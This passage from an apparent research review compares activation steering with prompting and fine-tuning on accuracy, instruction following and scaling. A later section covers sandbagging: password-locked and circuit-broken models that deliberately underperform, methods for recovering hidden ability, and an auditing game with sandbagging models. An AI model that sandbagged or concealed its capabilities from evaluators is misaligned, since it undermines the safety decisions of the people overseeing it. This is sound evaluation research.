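SteerScope, the benchmark in which Yang and colleagues tested PSR, covers 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It measures the strength of the concept and eleven side effects, including accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and the easiest level of MATH. The team rescales each side effect from 0 to 1 and averages them, so a composite of 0.12 means an average loss of 12 points out of 100.

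Pushing a concept harder generally increased the damage. At its best strength, PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite losses of 0.11 and 0.12. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without a larger composite loss. Because this result could depend on weighting all eleven side effects equally, the team also tried a million random weightings. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When the weightings heavily favoured a few side effects, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. An evaluator who cares about only one ability might therefore find a steering method that harms it less than a prompt does.

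SteerScope's accuracy tests measure only the accuracy lost to steering, using 20 MMLU and 20 TruthfulQA questions for each concept, and 20 MATH problems for each of 50 concepts. The vectors are unrelated to mathematics, so a loss on MATH is weak evidence about what a vector built from good solutions would do.

AXBENCH and SteerEval provide even less evidence about accuracy. SteerScope uses AXBENCH's judge instructions, which are to rate relevance by topic alone, regardless of how informative the reply is. A fluent reply on the right topic that mentions the concept can therefore get full marks even if its facts are wrong. These benchmarks are good evidence that prompts control the content of a text better than most vectors do, but they don't show whether steering helps a model answer correctly.

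### Accuracy with frozen settings

*RealControlBench* directly compares steering with prompting, but not with fine-tuning. It freezes each steering method's layer and strength, then counts correct answers on problems from MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The prompting condition adds a written instruction and leaves the activations unchanged.

The table gives the number of correct answers. LAT is the leading principal component of the differences between paired solutions.

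| Model | Test (problems) | Unsteered | Prompt | Difference in means | Principal component | LAT | Linear probe | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH (280) | 228 | 222 | 235 | 235 | 232 | 236 | 233 |
| Qwen3-8B | AMC (40) | 24 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME (30) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH (280) | 136 | 146 | 129 | 137 | 139 | 145 | 133 |
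| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AMC (40) | 10 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME (30) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH (280) | 141 | 134 | 141 | 143 | 139 | 143 | 142 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AMC (40) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AIME (30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | All (1,050) | 549 | 545 | 552 | 565 | 563 | 570 | 557 |

On the MATH problems, the best steering method added eight correct answers on Qwen (2.9 points), nine on Llama (3.2) and two on Gemma (0.7). An SAE feature, tested only on Gemma, led to two fewer correct answers. The linear probe was the best steering method, or tied for best, on all three models, although it had one of the lowest steering scores in AXBENCH. A method's rank at inserting concepts is therefore a poor guide to its effect on mathematics.

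These gains are about as large as chance would produce. If a useless vector changes 10% of the answers at random, as in the earlier calculation, its net change over 280 problems has a standard deviation of about 5.3 answers. The best of five such vectors would gain about six answers on average, not far from the eight and nine that the team found.

The evidence for steering is strongest when the results from all three models are combined. The linear probe got 21 more problems right out of 1,050, a gain of two percentage points. If we again assume that steering changes 10% of answers, the best of five independent useless vectors would do that well about one time in ten. The five real vectors come from the same solutions and probably share some of their effects, so a gain this large is somewhat less likely to occur by luck. It is more likely to occur by luck if steering changed more than 10%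 of the answers. The gain is plausible and similar in size to the small gains from fixed vectors on GSM8K.

With all five methods, Qwen solved four to eight more MATH problems than it did unsteered. These gains are not independent, because all five are measured against the same unsteered run, which may have scored slightly low by chance. Across the other two models, six results were higher than the unsteered score, four were lower and one was the same.

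### The jump on AIME, and the prompt's losses

The most striking result is that LAT raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score from three correct answers to eight. Prompting raised it to six. In the best case for steering, the model kept its three correct answers and added five. If gains and losses were equally likely, five gains and no losses would happen by chance once in 32 tries. LAT was also the best of five methods, which makes a chance result more likely. On Llama, LAT had the best AMC score but lowered the AIME score from two to one.

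Qwen3-8B scored 10% without steering. On a larger set of AIME problems, Zhu and colleagues measured 18.9% with its thinking mode off and 74% with it on. The 10% is closer to the first figure, so thinking may have been off here too. If so, turning it on through the prompt would be much simpler than steering and would probably raise the score far more than any of these vectors.

The prompting results on MATH need the same caution. With the instruction, Qwen answered six fewer problems correctly, Gemma seven fewer, and Llama ten more. Each change is between one and two standard deviations in the calculation above, and the net change is three fewer correct answers out of 840. The instruction therefore had no detectable effect on accuracy.

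The linear probe answered 25 more of the 1,050 problems correctly than the prompt did. This is modest evidence that a vector can beat a general instruction on mathematics, and it is weaker still because the comparison uses the best of five vectors. The instruction is also a weak baseline. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* found that a prompt with eight worked solutions beat the best steering method by a wide margin on Gemma models, and *RealControlBench* did not test such a prompt.

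### Following instructions and writing less

The differences are far too large to be due to chance when the task is to obey a simple rule. *RealControlBench* built vectors by contrasting questions that included an instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase", with the same questions without it. It then added the vectors while the model answered 200 new questions that had no instruction. A reply counted only if it obeyed the rule, made sense and answered the question.

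| Rule | Prompt, range over three models | Best steering, Qwen3-8B | Best steering, Llama-3.1-8B | Best steering, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case only | 88.5–97.5% | 89.5% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| One sentence only | 86–94% | 71.0% | 29.0% | 13.0% |
| No commas | 91–95% | 31.0% | 33.0% | 63.5% |
| End with a question | 89–94% | 15.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 91.5–97.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

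The team chose each vector's layer and strength using the same 200 questions, which favours steering, yet steering still did worse in nearly every comparison. On Gemma, it matched prompting at producing lower-case text. The pattern resembles SteerEval's in that a vector can change a general writing habit but cannot make the model produce a particular sentence at a particular place.

Prompting was also better at shortening solutions. The team built vectors from 64 pairs of long and short solutions to the same problems and tested them on all of MATH500. A written request for brevity cut the reasoning by 42% on Qwen, 30% on Llama and 38% on Gemma, but the models solved 18, 17 and 23 fewer of the 500 problems, respectively. Accuracy fell on all three models, by 58 answers in 1,500 overall, so the drop is almost certainly real. On Qwen and Gemma, no vector shortened the reasoning by more than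 about 3%. On Llama, the linear probe vector cut it by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%, a loss of 84 answers.

Zhuang and colleagues found the opposite. Steering with SEAL worked better than instructing the model to reflect less. They steered a small thinking model that produced a lot of rechecking, which a vector can suppress without changing the solution. *RealControlBench* turned off Qwen's thinking mode, which leaves less redundant text to remove.

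Steering did best against prompting on a test in which the model acts as an agent and uses tools over several turns. On Llama, the best vector raised the number of successful conversations from 18 to 42 out of 600, compared with 28 for the prompt. The increase over the unsteered model is too large to be luck, but a 7% success rate is of little practical use. The best vector beat the prompt by six conversations on Qwen and one on Gemma. Prompting was clearly ahead on all three models in a simpler version of the test, where the model had to ask for a missing detail or decline for lack of a tool, and then make the right tool call once it had what it needed. The prompt's success rate was 24.5% on Qwen, 20.8% on Llama and 45.3% on Gemma, against 18.3%, 4.0% and 26.5% for the best vectors.

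On another task, the models labeled proposed computer commands as safe or unsafe. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on Qwen and Gemma and lower on Llama, but no condition scored above 52%. Always answering "safe" would have scored 65% on Qwen's questions, 75% on Llama's and 86% on Gemma's, so these small differences mean little.

### Why a prompt can do more than a vector

An appendix to *RealControlBench* works out when a vector could match a prompt. For a single question, it defines g as a score for the desired behaviour and s as the gradient of g, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises g fastest. Adding a small vector δ to the activation changes g by about s·δ, so the best vector of length B points along s and raises g by about B‖s‖. On that question, this vector would do at least as well as a prompt whose only effect was to move the same activation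 by a distance of B.

This guarantee doesn't extend to a whole test, because the gradient changes from question to question while the vector stays the same. Suppose the gradient s is (3, 4) on one question and B is 1, so the best vector is (0.6, 0.8), which gains 5. If s is (4, −3) on the next question, the same vector gains 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. A prompt can move each activation in a different direction, because the model processes the prompt together with the question.

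The same mathematics explains why side effects grow with the gain. Let θ be the angle between s and the gradient of another score that the vector should leave unchanged, such as accuracy. The largest gain possible without changing that score is B‖s‖ sin θ, which is the full gain at 90°, half of it at 30°, and almost none near 0°.

Unlike a vector added at one point, a prompt also leaves its tokens in the context, where attention heads in every layer can draw on them when they become relevant. This probably explains the scores of zero on "Hope this helps!". With the instruction in its context, a model can write its answer normally and follow the instruction at the end. The vector pushes in the same direction from the first word to the last and carries no signal about when the answer is finished.

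## Does steering work on larger and post-trained models?

Most of the accuracy gains described so far come from models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Steering could lose its value on a larger or more thoroughly trained model because the vector changes the answers less, or because the model already gets right what the vector used to fix, either on its own or with a good prompt. There is good evidence that better prompting shrinks the advantage of steering. There is less evidence that vectors themselves weaken as models grow, and it mostly concerns simple difference-in-means vectors.

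### Function vectors and task vectors on 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three methods that earlier papers had tried on only a few models, using up to 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, replace the worked examples in a prompt. The team tested these two on 11 simple tasks, such as opposites, past tenses, capitals and translation. For each model and task, they compared accuracy with the vector and no examples to accuracy with five examples. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the vector came close enough to the five-example accuracy.

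| Share of the five-example score reached | Function vector, standard settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The "best settings" column is a generous estimate because it reports the best score on 50 test words from all the combinations tried. The team tested eight numbers of attention heads and eight strengths at every layer, or about 2,000 combinations in a 32-layer model. Even so, in 24% of pairings no combination reached half of the five-example score.

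Da Silva and colleagues blame function vectors' assumption that a few attention heads carry the task in every model. On the country-capitals task, GPT-J almost reached its best score with two of its 448 heads. Mistral-7B needed 128 of its 1,024 heads before the vector had any effect, and its score kept rising up to 512 heads. They looked for an explanation in the models' architectures but found no pattern.

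Model size did not predict whether steering failed. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, while function vectors did especially badly in Gemma 2 27B. On average, post-training helped function vectors and hurt task vectors.

Function vectors that fall short of a prompt with five examples can still reliably improve on a prompt with none. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with a prompt without examples, the vectors raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 points and lowered accuracy in at most 1% of cases. They worked best on tasks where the model already had some success without them, as one would expect if they bring out existing abilities.

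### DoLa beyond the first LLaMA

DoLa, the third method, converts an earlier layer's activation into next-token probabilities at each step, then favours the tokens whose probability has risen by the largest factor by the final layer. It adds no vector. The idea is that factual knowledge enters late in the network. If "Sydney" goes from 0.4 to 0.5 and "Canberra" from 0.1 to 0.3, DoLa picks "Canberra" because its probability has tripled, even though "Sydney" is still more probable.

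The original paper reported large gains on the first LLaMA models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, where the model must rank a true continuation of a news text above false ones. The table gives accuracy for the best settings they found for each model.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | With DoLa | FACTOR | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
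| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 82% | 82% |

On TruthfulQA, DoLa helped two models, made no difference to five and hurt three. None of the three largest models improved. The team found that in most models the probabilities of the right and wrong answers stay low until a late layer and then rise sharply together, so an earlier layer gives little information about which answer is right.

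Part of the original gain also came from a scoring error. The original paper added up DoLa's raw scores without turning them back into probabilities. Those scores were all positive, so every extra word raised an answer's total, and on some TruthfulQA questions the longest answer is the true one. Fixing the error lowered LLaMA 7B's MC2 score from 64% to 52%, still well above the 41% it gets without DoLa.

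### Gemini: the vector held up and the prompt caught up

The clearest test of whether the vector weakens or the baseline improves comes from Google DeepMind, where Alex Turner and colleagues tried to make Gemini models more factual. Turner reported in January 2025 that difference-in-means vectors had worked on Gemini 1.0 but, on early evidence, not on Gemini 1.5. The team therefore trained a vector on 256 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions to raise the probability of the right answer over a wrong one. They compared it with putting the same 256 questions in the prompt and with LoRA fine-tuning. The first column is for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of two models. The second is for the updated version, and its unsteered score suggests that it is also for Flash.

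| Condition | Gemini 1.5, first version | Gemini 1.5, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Trained vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

The vector's gain was 16 points on the first version and 17.6 on the second, while the gain from the examples grew from 4 points to 20. Turner thinks the first version was poor at learning from examples in its prompt, which the team noticed only in hindsight. The prompt's final lead over the vector is only six or seven questions, which could be luck, but a tie was enough to end the project because a prompt is far simpler to use. In AXBENCH, prompting also improved much more than trained steering from the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

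Other signs of a general gain in truthfulness also disappeared. On the first version of Flash, the vector seemed to raise accuracy on HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up answers, from 25% to 56%. The team later found that the labels were reversed, so if each question had two options, accuracy had actually fallen from 75% to 44%. On TruthfulQA, a judge model preferred the first version's written answers with steering 56.6% of the time, but steering made the second version's answers slightly worse. In a forum post about the work, Turner and Mark Kurzeja call the result "largely negative".

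TruthfulQA's answer options also give away many of the answers, as Turner later showed, so the vector may have learned patterns in the options. The same concern applies to the 256 examples and to LoRA.

### Why the same vector helps one question and hurts another

The effect of steering varies widely between questions, which average scores don't show. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours and opinions. On average, steering moved the model's preference towards the intended answer, but it moved the preference away from that answer on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. The results differed little across seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute the vector.

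Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on behaviours whose example pairs agreed, meaning that their activation differences pointed in similar directions. For example, if the differences for two pairs of answers are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), but the similarity is only 0.32, and the vector describes neither pair well. Effects were also larger, and reversals fewer, for behaviours whose two sets of activations overlapped little, which is the measure Hundia and colleagues used to shortlist layers.

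Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets, five of them about truthfulness. Their measure divides the squared length of the steering vector by the spread of the activations within each set. Its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.76 overall and 0.69 to 0.82 within each model. In the Qwen and Llama families it was slightly lower in the larger model (0.77 against 0.81, and 0.69 against 0.75). In artificial activations they built with a known true direction, the measure closely tracked how near the difference in means came to that direction.

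The rule has exceptions. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) covered 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, and found that separation did not predict whether steering succeeded. A poor choice of settings can also make a behaviour look impossible to steer. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), hundreds of concepts that seemed unsteerable could be steered once the vector came from different tokens or layers.

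Steering may fail to improve accuracy because the "error" direction overlaps with abilities the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a kind of failure that a probe could detect on medical questions. The probe's confidence on a question had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of steering on that question. About 88% of the contrast between failures and successes was shared with computation that the task requires, and deleting the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

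### Does the effect shrink with size?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, used difference-in-means vectors on questions about refusing dangerous requests. The peak effect fell as the models grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters, and they fitted it with

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

where x is the size in billions. The formula gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. It is a weak basis for a scaling law, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three falling points. Ali and colleagues tried every layer but describe no search over strength. Raj points out that activations differ in length between layers and models, so the same strength can be a hard push in one model and a gentle one in another. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical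 length of an activation at that layer. Without such a correction, some of the apparent decline could come from pushing the larger models too gently.

Bao's comparison of several methods in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (2026) suggests that how researchers build a steering vector matters more than model size. Bao scored each method from 0 to 100 on how well it made a model refuse and stopped it from refusing. Difference in means scored 37 on the small Phi-3.5-mini, 28 on Llama-3.1-8B and 11 on Llama-3.1-70B. RePS, a trained vector, scored 91, 89 and 86 on the same models, so a trained vector can still control a 70-billion-parameter model. Bao's own trained method scored 46, 95 and 91. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which newer and larger models were easier to steer with some methods.

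Steering may change a model's factual answers less easily than its refusals. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal test that tried to make Google's Gemma 3 models call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The steering vector came from a single pair of words. The smaller models gave the wrong answer, but the larger ones became incoherent first. The post's author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which could make it harder to push them into errors. The test did not examine whether steering can correct errors.

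Direct evidence on how model size affects accuracy gains is mixed. Ye and colleagues' gains on GSM8K shrank as their Qwen models grew. But Skifstad and colleagues' gains on TruthfulQA were largest in their 32-billion-parameter model, and the hybrids of base and thinking models closed more of the gap at 14 and 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Steering can also have large side effects in big models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a method that steers only tokens on the wrong side of an "honesty" boundary cut Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points. Ordinary neutral text fell on the wrong side in that model, so the method steered text that needed no correction.

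### Instruction-tuned and thinking models

Instruction tuning mostly makes task-like vectors work better. In Nadaf's experiment, it raised steered accuracy by 21 points for Llama, 9 for Gemma and 7 for Mistral. Davidson and colleagues traced the benefit for vectors built from written instructions to two stages of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The one-billion-parameter models, the weakest they tried, gained least from these vectors.

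Steering that works on a model can stop working after reasoning training. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, used questions that tempt people into errors such as ignoring base rates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing the strength of a probe direction from +5 to −5 raised the share of answers with the tempting error from 31% to 69%. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture, the share moved by at most five points and in no consistent direction, although a probe could still detect the distinction. They kept the strength on a fixed scale, so a better-calibrated vector might have worked. SEAL and similar methods do control how much R1-distilled models reflect.

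The baseline also changes. On the same benchmark, the instruction-tuned OLMo-3 32B gave the tempting answer 19.6% of the time, while its thinking version did so 0.4% of the time. The thinking version's other answers aren't necessarily correct, but a vector against this bias has almost nothing left to remove.

### Models that resist or detect steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models with SAE features unrelated to the question, such as one for body positions during a question about probability. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with a remark like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer while the steering continued. This happened in 3.8% of its replies and under 1% of those from the four smaller models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies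 contained such a restart. Prompting the model to stop if it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

McKenzie and colleagues cannot tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. In their ICML summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, they add that the model's own off-topic text often triggers the restart. A vector that improves answers produces no such text, so this kind of resistance may matter little for accuracy. Even in the 70-billion-parameter model, fewer than 4% of steered replies recovered this way.

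Models trained to detect steering do not resist it better either. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) tested whether seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters could tell when a concept had been inserted into their activations. Before any special training, they detected it 0% to 8% of the time. After fine-tuning, the best model detected new concepts 95.5% of the time, with no false alarms. But when five of the models were steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, the fine-tuned versions all gave the targeted wrong answer more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Fine-tuning may itself have weakened the models, since at full strength it cut Gemma 2 9B's GSM8K score from 82.8% to 13.0%.

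### How far the evidence reaches

Few accuracy results exist for models above 32 billion parameters. They include DoLa's accuracy losses on 70-billion-parameter models, function vectors on one-word tasks, a feature that replaced a step-by-step prompt in Llama-3.3-70B, and the Gemini work on a single flawed test. The developers of the strongest models of 2026 keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on those models.

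The usual tests would also reveal little, because such models already score near the maximum on them. A model that scores 97% on GSM8K gets only about 40 questions wrong. The fixed vector in Ye and colleagues' Qwen experiments removed 11% to 16% of errors. The same reduction here would fix four to six answers, raising the score by less than half a point, which is smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testing whether steering still helps such a model would require harder questions, and enough of them to detect a small gain.

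## Should evaluators who hold the weights use steering?

A test score records what a model did with one prompt on one occasion, but anyone deciding whether the model is safe to release needs to know what it could do. A model can score below its ability because of a poor prompt or bad settings, or because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. Le and colleagues point out that tests which vary only the prompt give a lower bound on ability. They cite Che and colleagues, who argue that tampering with weights or activations gives something closer to an upper bound.

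Fixed vectors have mostly added one to four points on mathematics tests when the model was already trying, and the best frozen method in *RealControlBench* added about two. Steering has added 80 points or more to models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A model that is trying gets questions wrong for many different reasons, and a fixed vector can correct only a cause that many questions share. Nearly all of a sandbagging model's extra errors have a single cause, which is present on every question. Success with sandbagging models is therefore weak evidence that steering would help a model that is already trying.

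### Models locked with a password

Sandbagging is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows their true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by deliberately hiding an ability. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself, so asking a model to act as a professional translator qualifies, but pasting in a French–English dictionary does not. The ability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know which prompt works.

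The team built such a model by fine-tuning it to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could then measure the model's true ability with the password and test whether an elicitation method recovered that ability without the password.

Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. On MMLU, it took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a worked solution contains far more information than the letter of the right option, which carries at most two bits when there are four options. Demonstrations that were often wrong gave lower scores, no matter how many the team used.

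### Copying the value from an honest run

In August 2026 Le and colleagues challenged a conclusion they attribute to Hofstätter and colleagues, that prompting and fine-tuning can unlock such models but steering fails. Le and colleagues' method, which sets an activation's coordinate to its value in an honest run, recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven locked models. The table shows the percentage of the gap that this and other methods recovered on six of those models.

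| Model | Coordinate set to honest value | Fine-tuning | Direction deleted | Noise added to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 101 | 101 | 77 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98 | 100 | 61 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 |

Steering does as well as fine-tuning here, and the largest models show no sign of a decline. The team also tried the method on the locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. The earlier verdict therefore depended heavily on the kind of edit, at least for multiple-choice questions.

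The method needs little data. Two pairs of honest and sandbagging runs recovered 97% of the gap, and five pairs recovered all of it. The choice of layers matters more. On three locked models, editing five well-chosen layers recovered 97% to 100%, while editing five random ones recovered 74% to 82%.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) explain why in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. In their account, early layers write a signal to underperform along one direction of the residual stream, and a later layer uses that signal when it settles on an answer. An edit made too early fails because later layers write the signal again, and one made too late fails because the answer is already settled. In one locked Llama-3-8B, layer 15 wrote the signal most strongly and the answer began to settle around layer 22. Editing any single layer from 11 to 19 recovered the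 ability.

A single edit succeeded in 28 of 33 models that the team had locked by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with a median recovery of 96%. One of the failures was a Qwen2.5-7B model that was still writing the signal after its answer had begun to settle. In that model, one edit recovered 44% of the gap and five edits recovered 76%.

### Forty labelled answers in place of the password

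The biggest practical obstacle to the method is that an evaluator doesn't have the password, and so has no honest activations to copy. Without any reference from password runs, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge.

Telling the model to answer badly, then well, and using the difference did not work on the fine-tuned locks. The direction from this contrast was nearly at right angles to the direction in the locks, and editing along it recovered about 0%. The comparison with honest answers has to involve the same kind of sandbagging that the evaluator wants to undo.

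*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, September 2026) replaced the honest run with correct answers. For a few questions with known answers, the method calculates how a small shift in the activations at one layer would change the scores of the answer letters. It then moves the activations step by step, applying the same shift to every question, until the correct letters rise towards the top. The shifted activations take the place of those from the honest run.

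Steering with 40 labelled questions raised average accuracy on new grade-school science questions from 5% to 85% across six locked models. Fine-tuning on the same 40 questions reached 88%, and the models scored 92% when answering honestly. The results for the four Llama and Mistral locks are below. On both Qwen2.5-7B locks, steering reached at least 93%.

| Model and lock | Locked | Steering, honest run | Steering, 40 labels | Fine-tuning, 40 labels | Honest score |
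|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, told to answer wrongly | 14% | 91% | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, password | 2% | 91% | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B, told to answer wrongly | 6% | 75% | 69% | 88% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B, password | 2% | 2% | 72% | 70% | 91% |

The last row is the most useful for an evaluator. Copying the honest value did nothing for this lock, but steering with labelled answers unlocked most of the ability. The team found the same on a second Qwen lock, where steering with labels reached 82% and copying the honest value reached at most 3%. With only four labels on Llama's password lock, steering reached 78% and fine-tuning 57%.

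The method overfits easily. A version that moved the labelled questions exactly to their targets got 92% of those questions right but only 61% of new ones. The version in the table uses only the five directions that most influence the answers, and scored 84% on the labelled questions and 85% on new ones.

The new vectors were also almost at right angles to those from honest runs, so a vector that unlocks a model is poor evidence of where in the model the locking mechanism is. Wang and Veitch found much the same for truthfulness.

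These results come from four-option science questions, with 100 questions per test. The vectors transferred to a second science test, where steering scored 68% and fine-tuning scored 73%, but Tan and colleagues did not test written answers. Anyone with 40 labels can also fine-tune, which scored slightly higher on average.

### Locks that resist

A lock called circuit breaking defeats nearly all of these edits. Here it retrains the model to push its activations away from their usual values at many layers whenever the password is missing. On models locked this way, Le and colleagues recovered −11% of the gap, compared with 99% on the ordinary password lock. Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The models still had the ability, because they answered well when given the password.

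The scoring method can hide this failure. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the team scored only the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and steering recovered 35% of the gap with coherent text. An evaluator who checks only the letters would conclude that steering had recovered most of the gap.

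Tan and colleagues did open circuit-broken locks. They stored what the attention heads compute from the password and supplied it again when the model processed a question without one. This recovered everything, and they prove that it is equivalent to putting the password in the prompt. Wrong passwords of the same form worked just as well, so by the same proof an evaluator could have typed one of those into the prompt. These locks therefore accept more than the correct password, and a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have no string that unlocks it.

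Written answers are harder to recover than multiple-choice ones. On locked models that specialise in code, Le and colleagues recovered 92% to 105% of the performance gap on writing working programs. On the general model Qwen3-4B they recovered 39%, and the edit lowered the score by 22 points when the model had the password. They also used reinforcement learning to make models sandbag in free-form answers. In three of the four models where this worked, no edit recovered the ability without damaging the text.

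### No method wins on every lock

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, compared simple prompts, fine-tuning and a trained edit to selected attention heads. They chose heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model sandbagged. For the password-locked models, they did this without the password. In place of honest runs, they used runs in which they had written the start of the model's answer.

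The table gives accuracy on MMLU for the two models told to underperform, and on the final test for four locked versions of Mistral-7B. "Answer started" means the team wrote the opening words of the reply, committing the model to giving the correct answer. The last two columns are averages over five runs that used the same small number of correct demonstrations (four for the models told to underperform).

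| Model and lock | Five examples in prompt | Answer started | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Trained head edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, told to underperform | 73.0% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, told to underperform | 20.0% | 27.8% | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| Mistral base, password | 57.8% | 57.0% | 39.2% | 52.3% |
| Mistral instruct, password | 51.4% | 50.3% | 21.5% | 51.6% |
| Mistral base, circuit-broken | 26.8% | 60.8% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
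| Mistral instruct, circuit-broken | 28.1% | 25.4% | 34.0% | 39.2% |

The best method changes from row to row. Prompts were enough for Qwen and for the two password locks, but they left most of Llama's ability hidden. Fine-tuning did very well on Llama and badly on the password locks. The head edit was never far behind the best method, and its results varied less between runs. On Llama, its standard deviation was 1.6 points, compared with 11.6 for fine-tuning.

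Fine-tuning looks much less reliable here than it did for Greenblatt and colleagues, probably because four multiple-choice demonstrations contain so little information. The scores on the circuit-broken models may also be too high, since Le's team found answer letters so misleading.

### An auditing game

The researchers in all these experiments know from the start that their model is locked, which an evaluator doesn't know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well people can tell whether a model is locked.

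A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers made from Llama-3.3-70B. One, Cedar, imitated the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B on most tasks, and the other, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security challenges that involve tools. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to draw suspicion. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, then 80 more in which it could train them.

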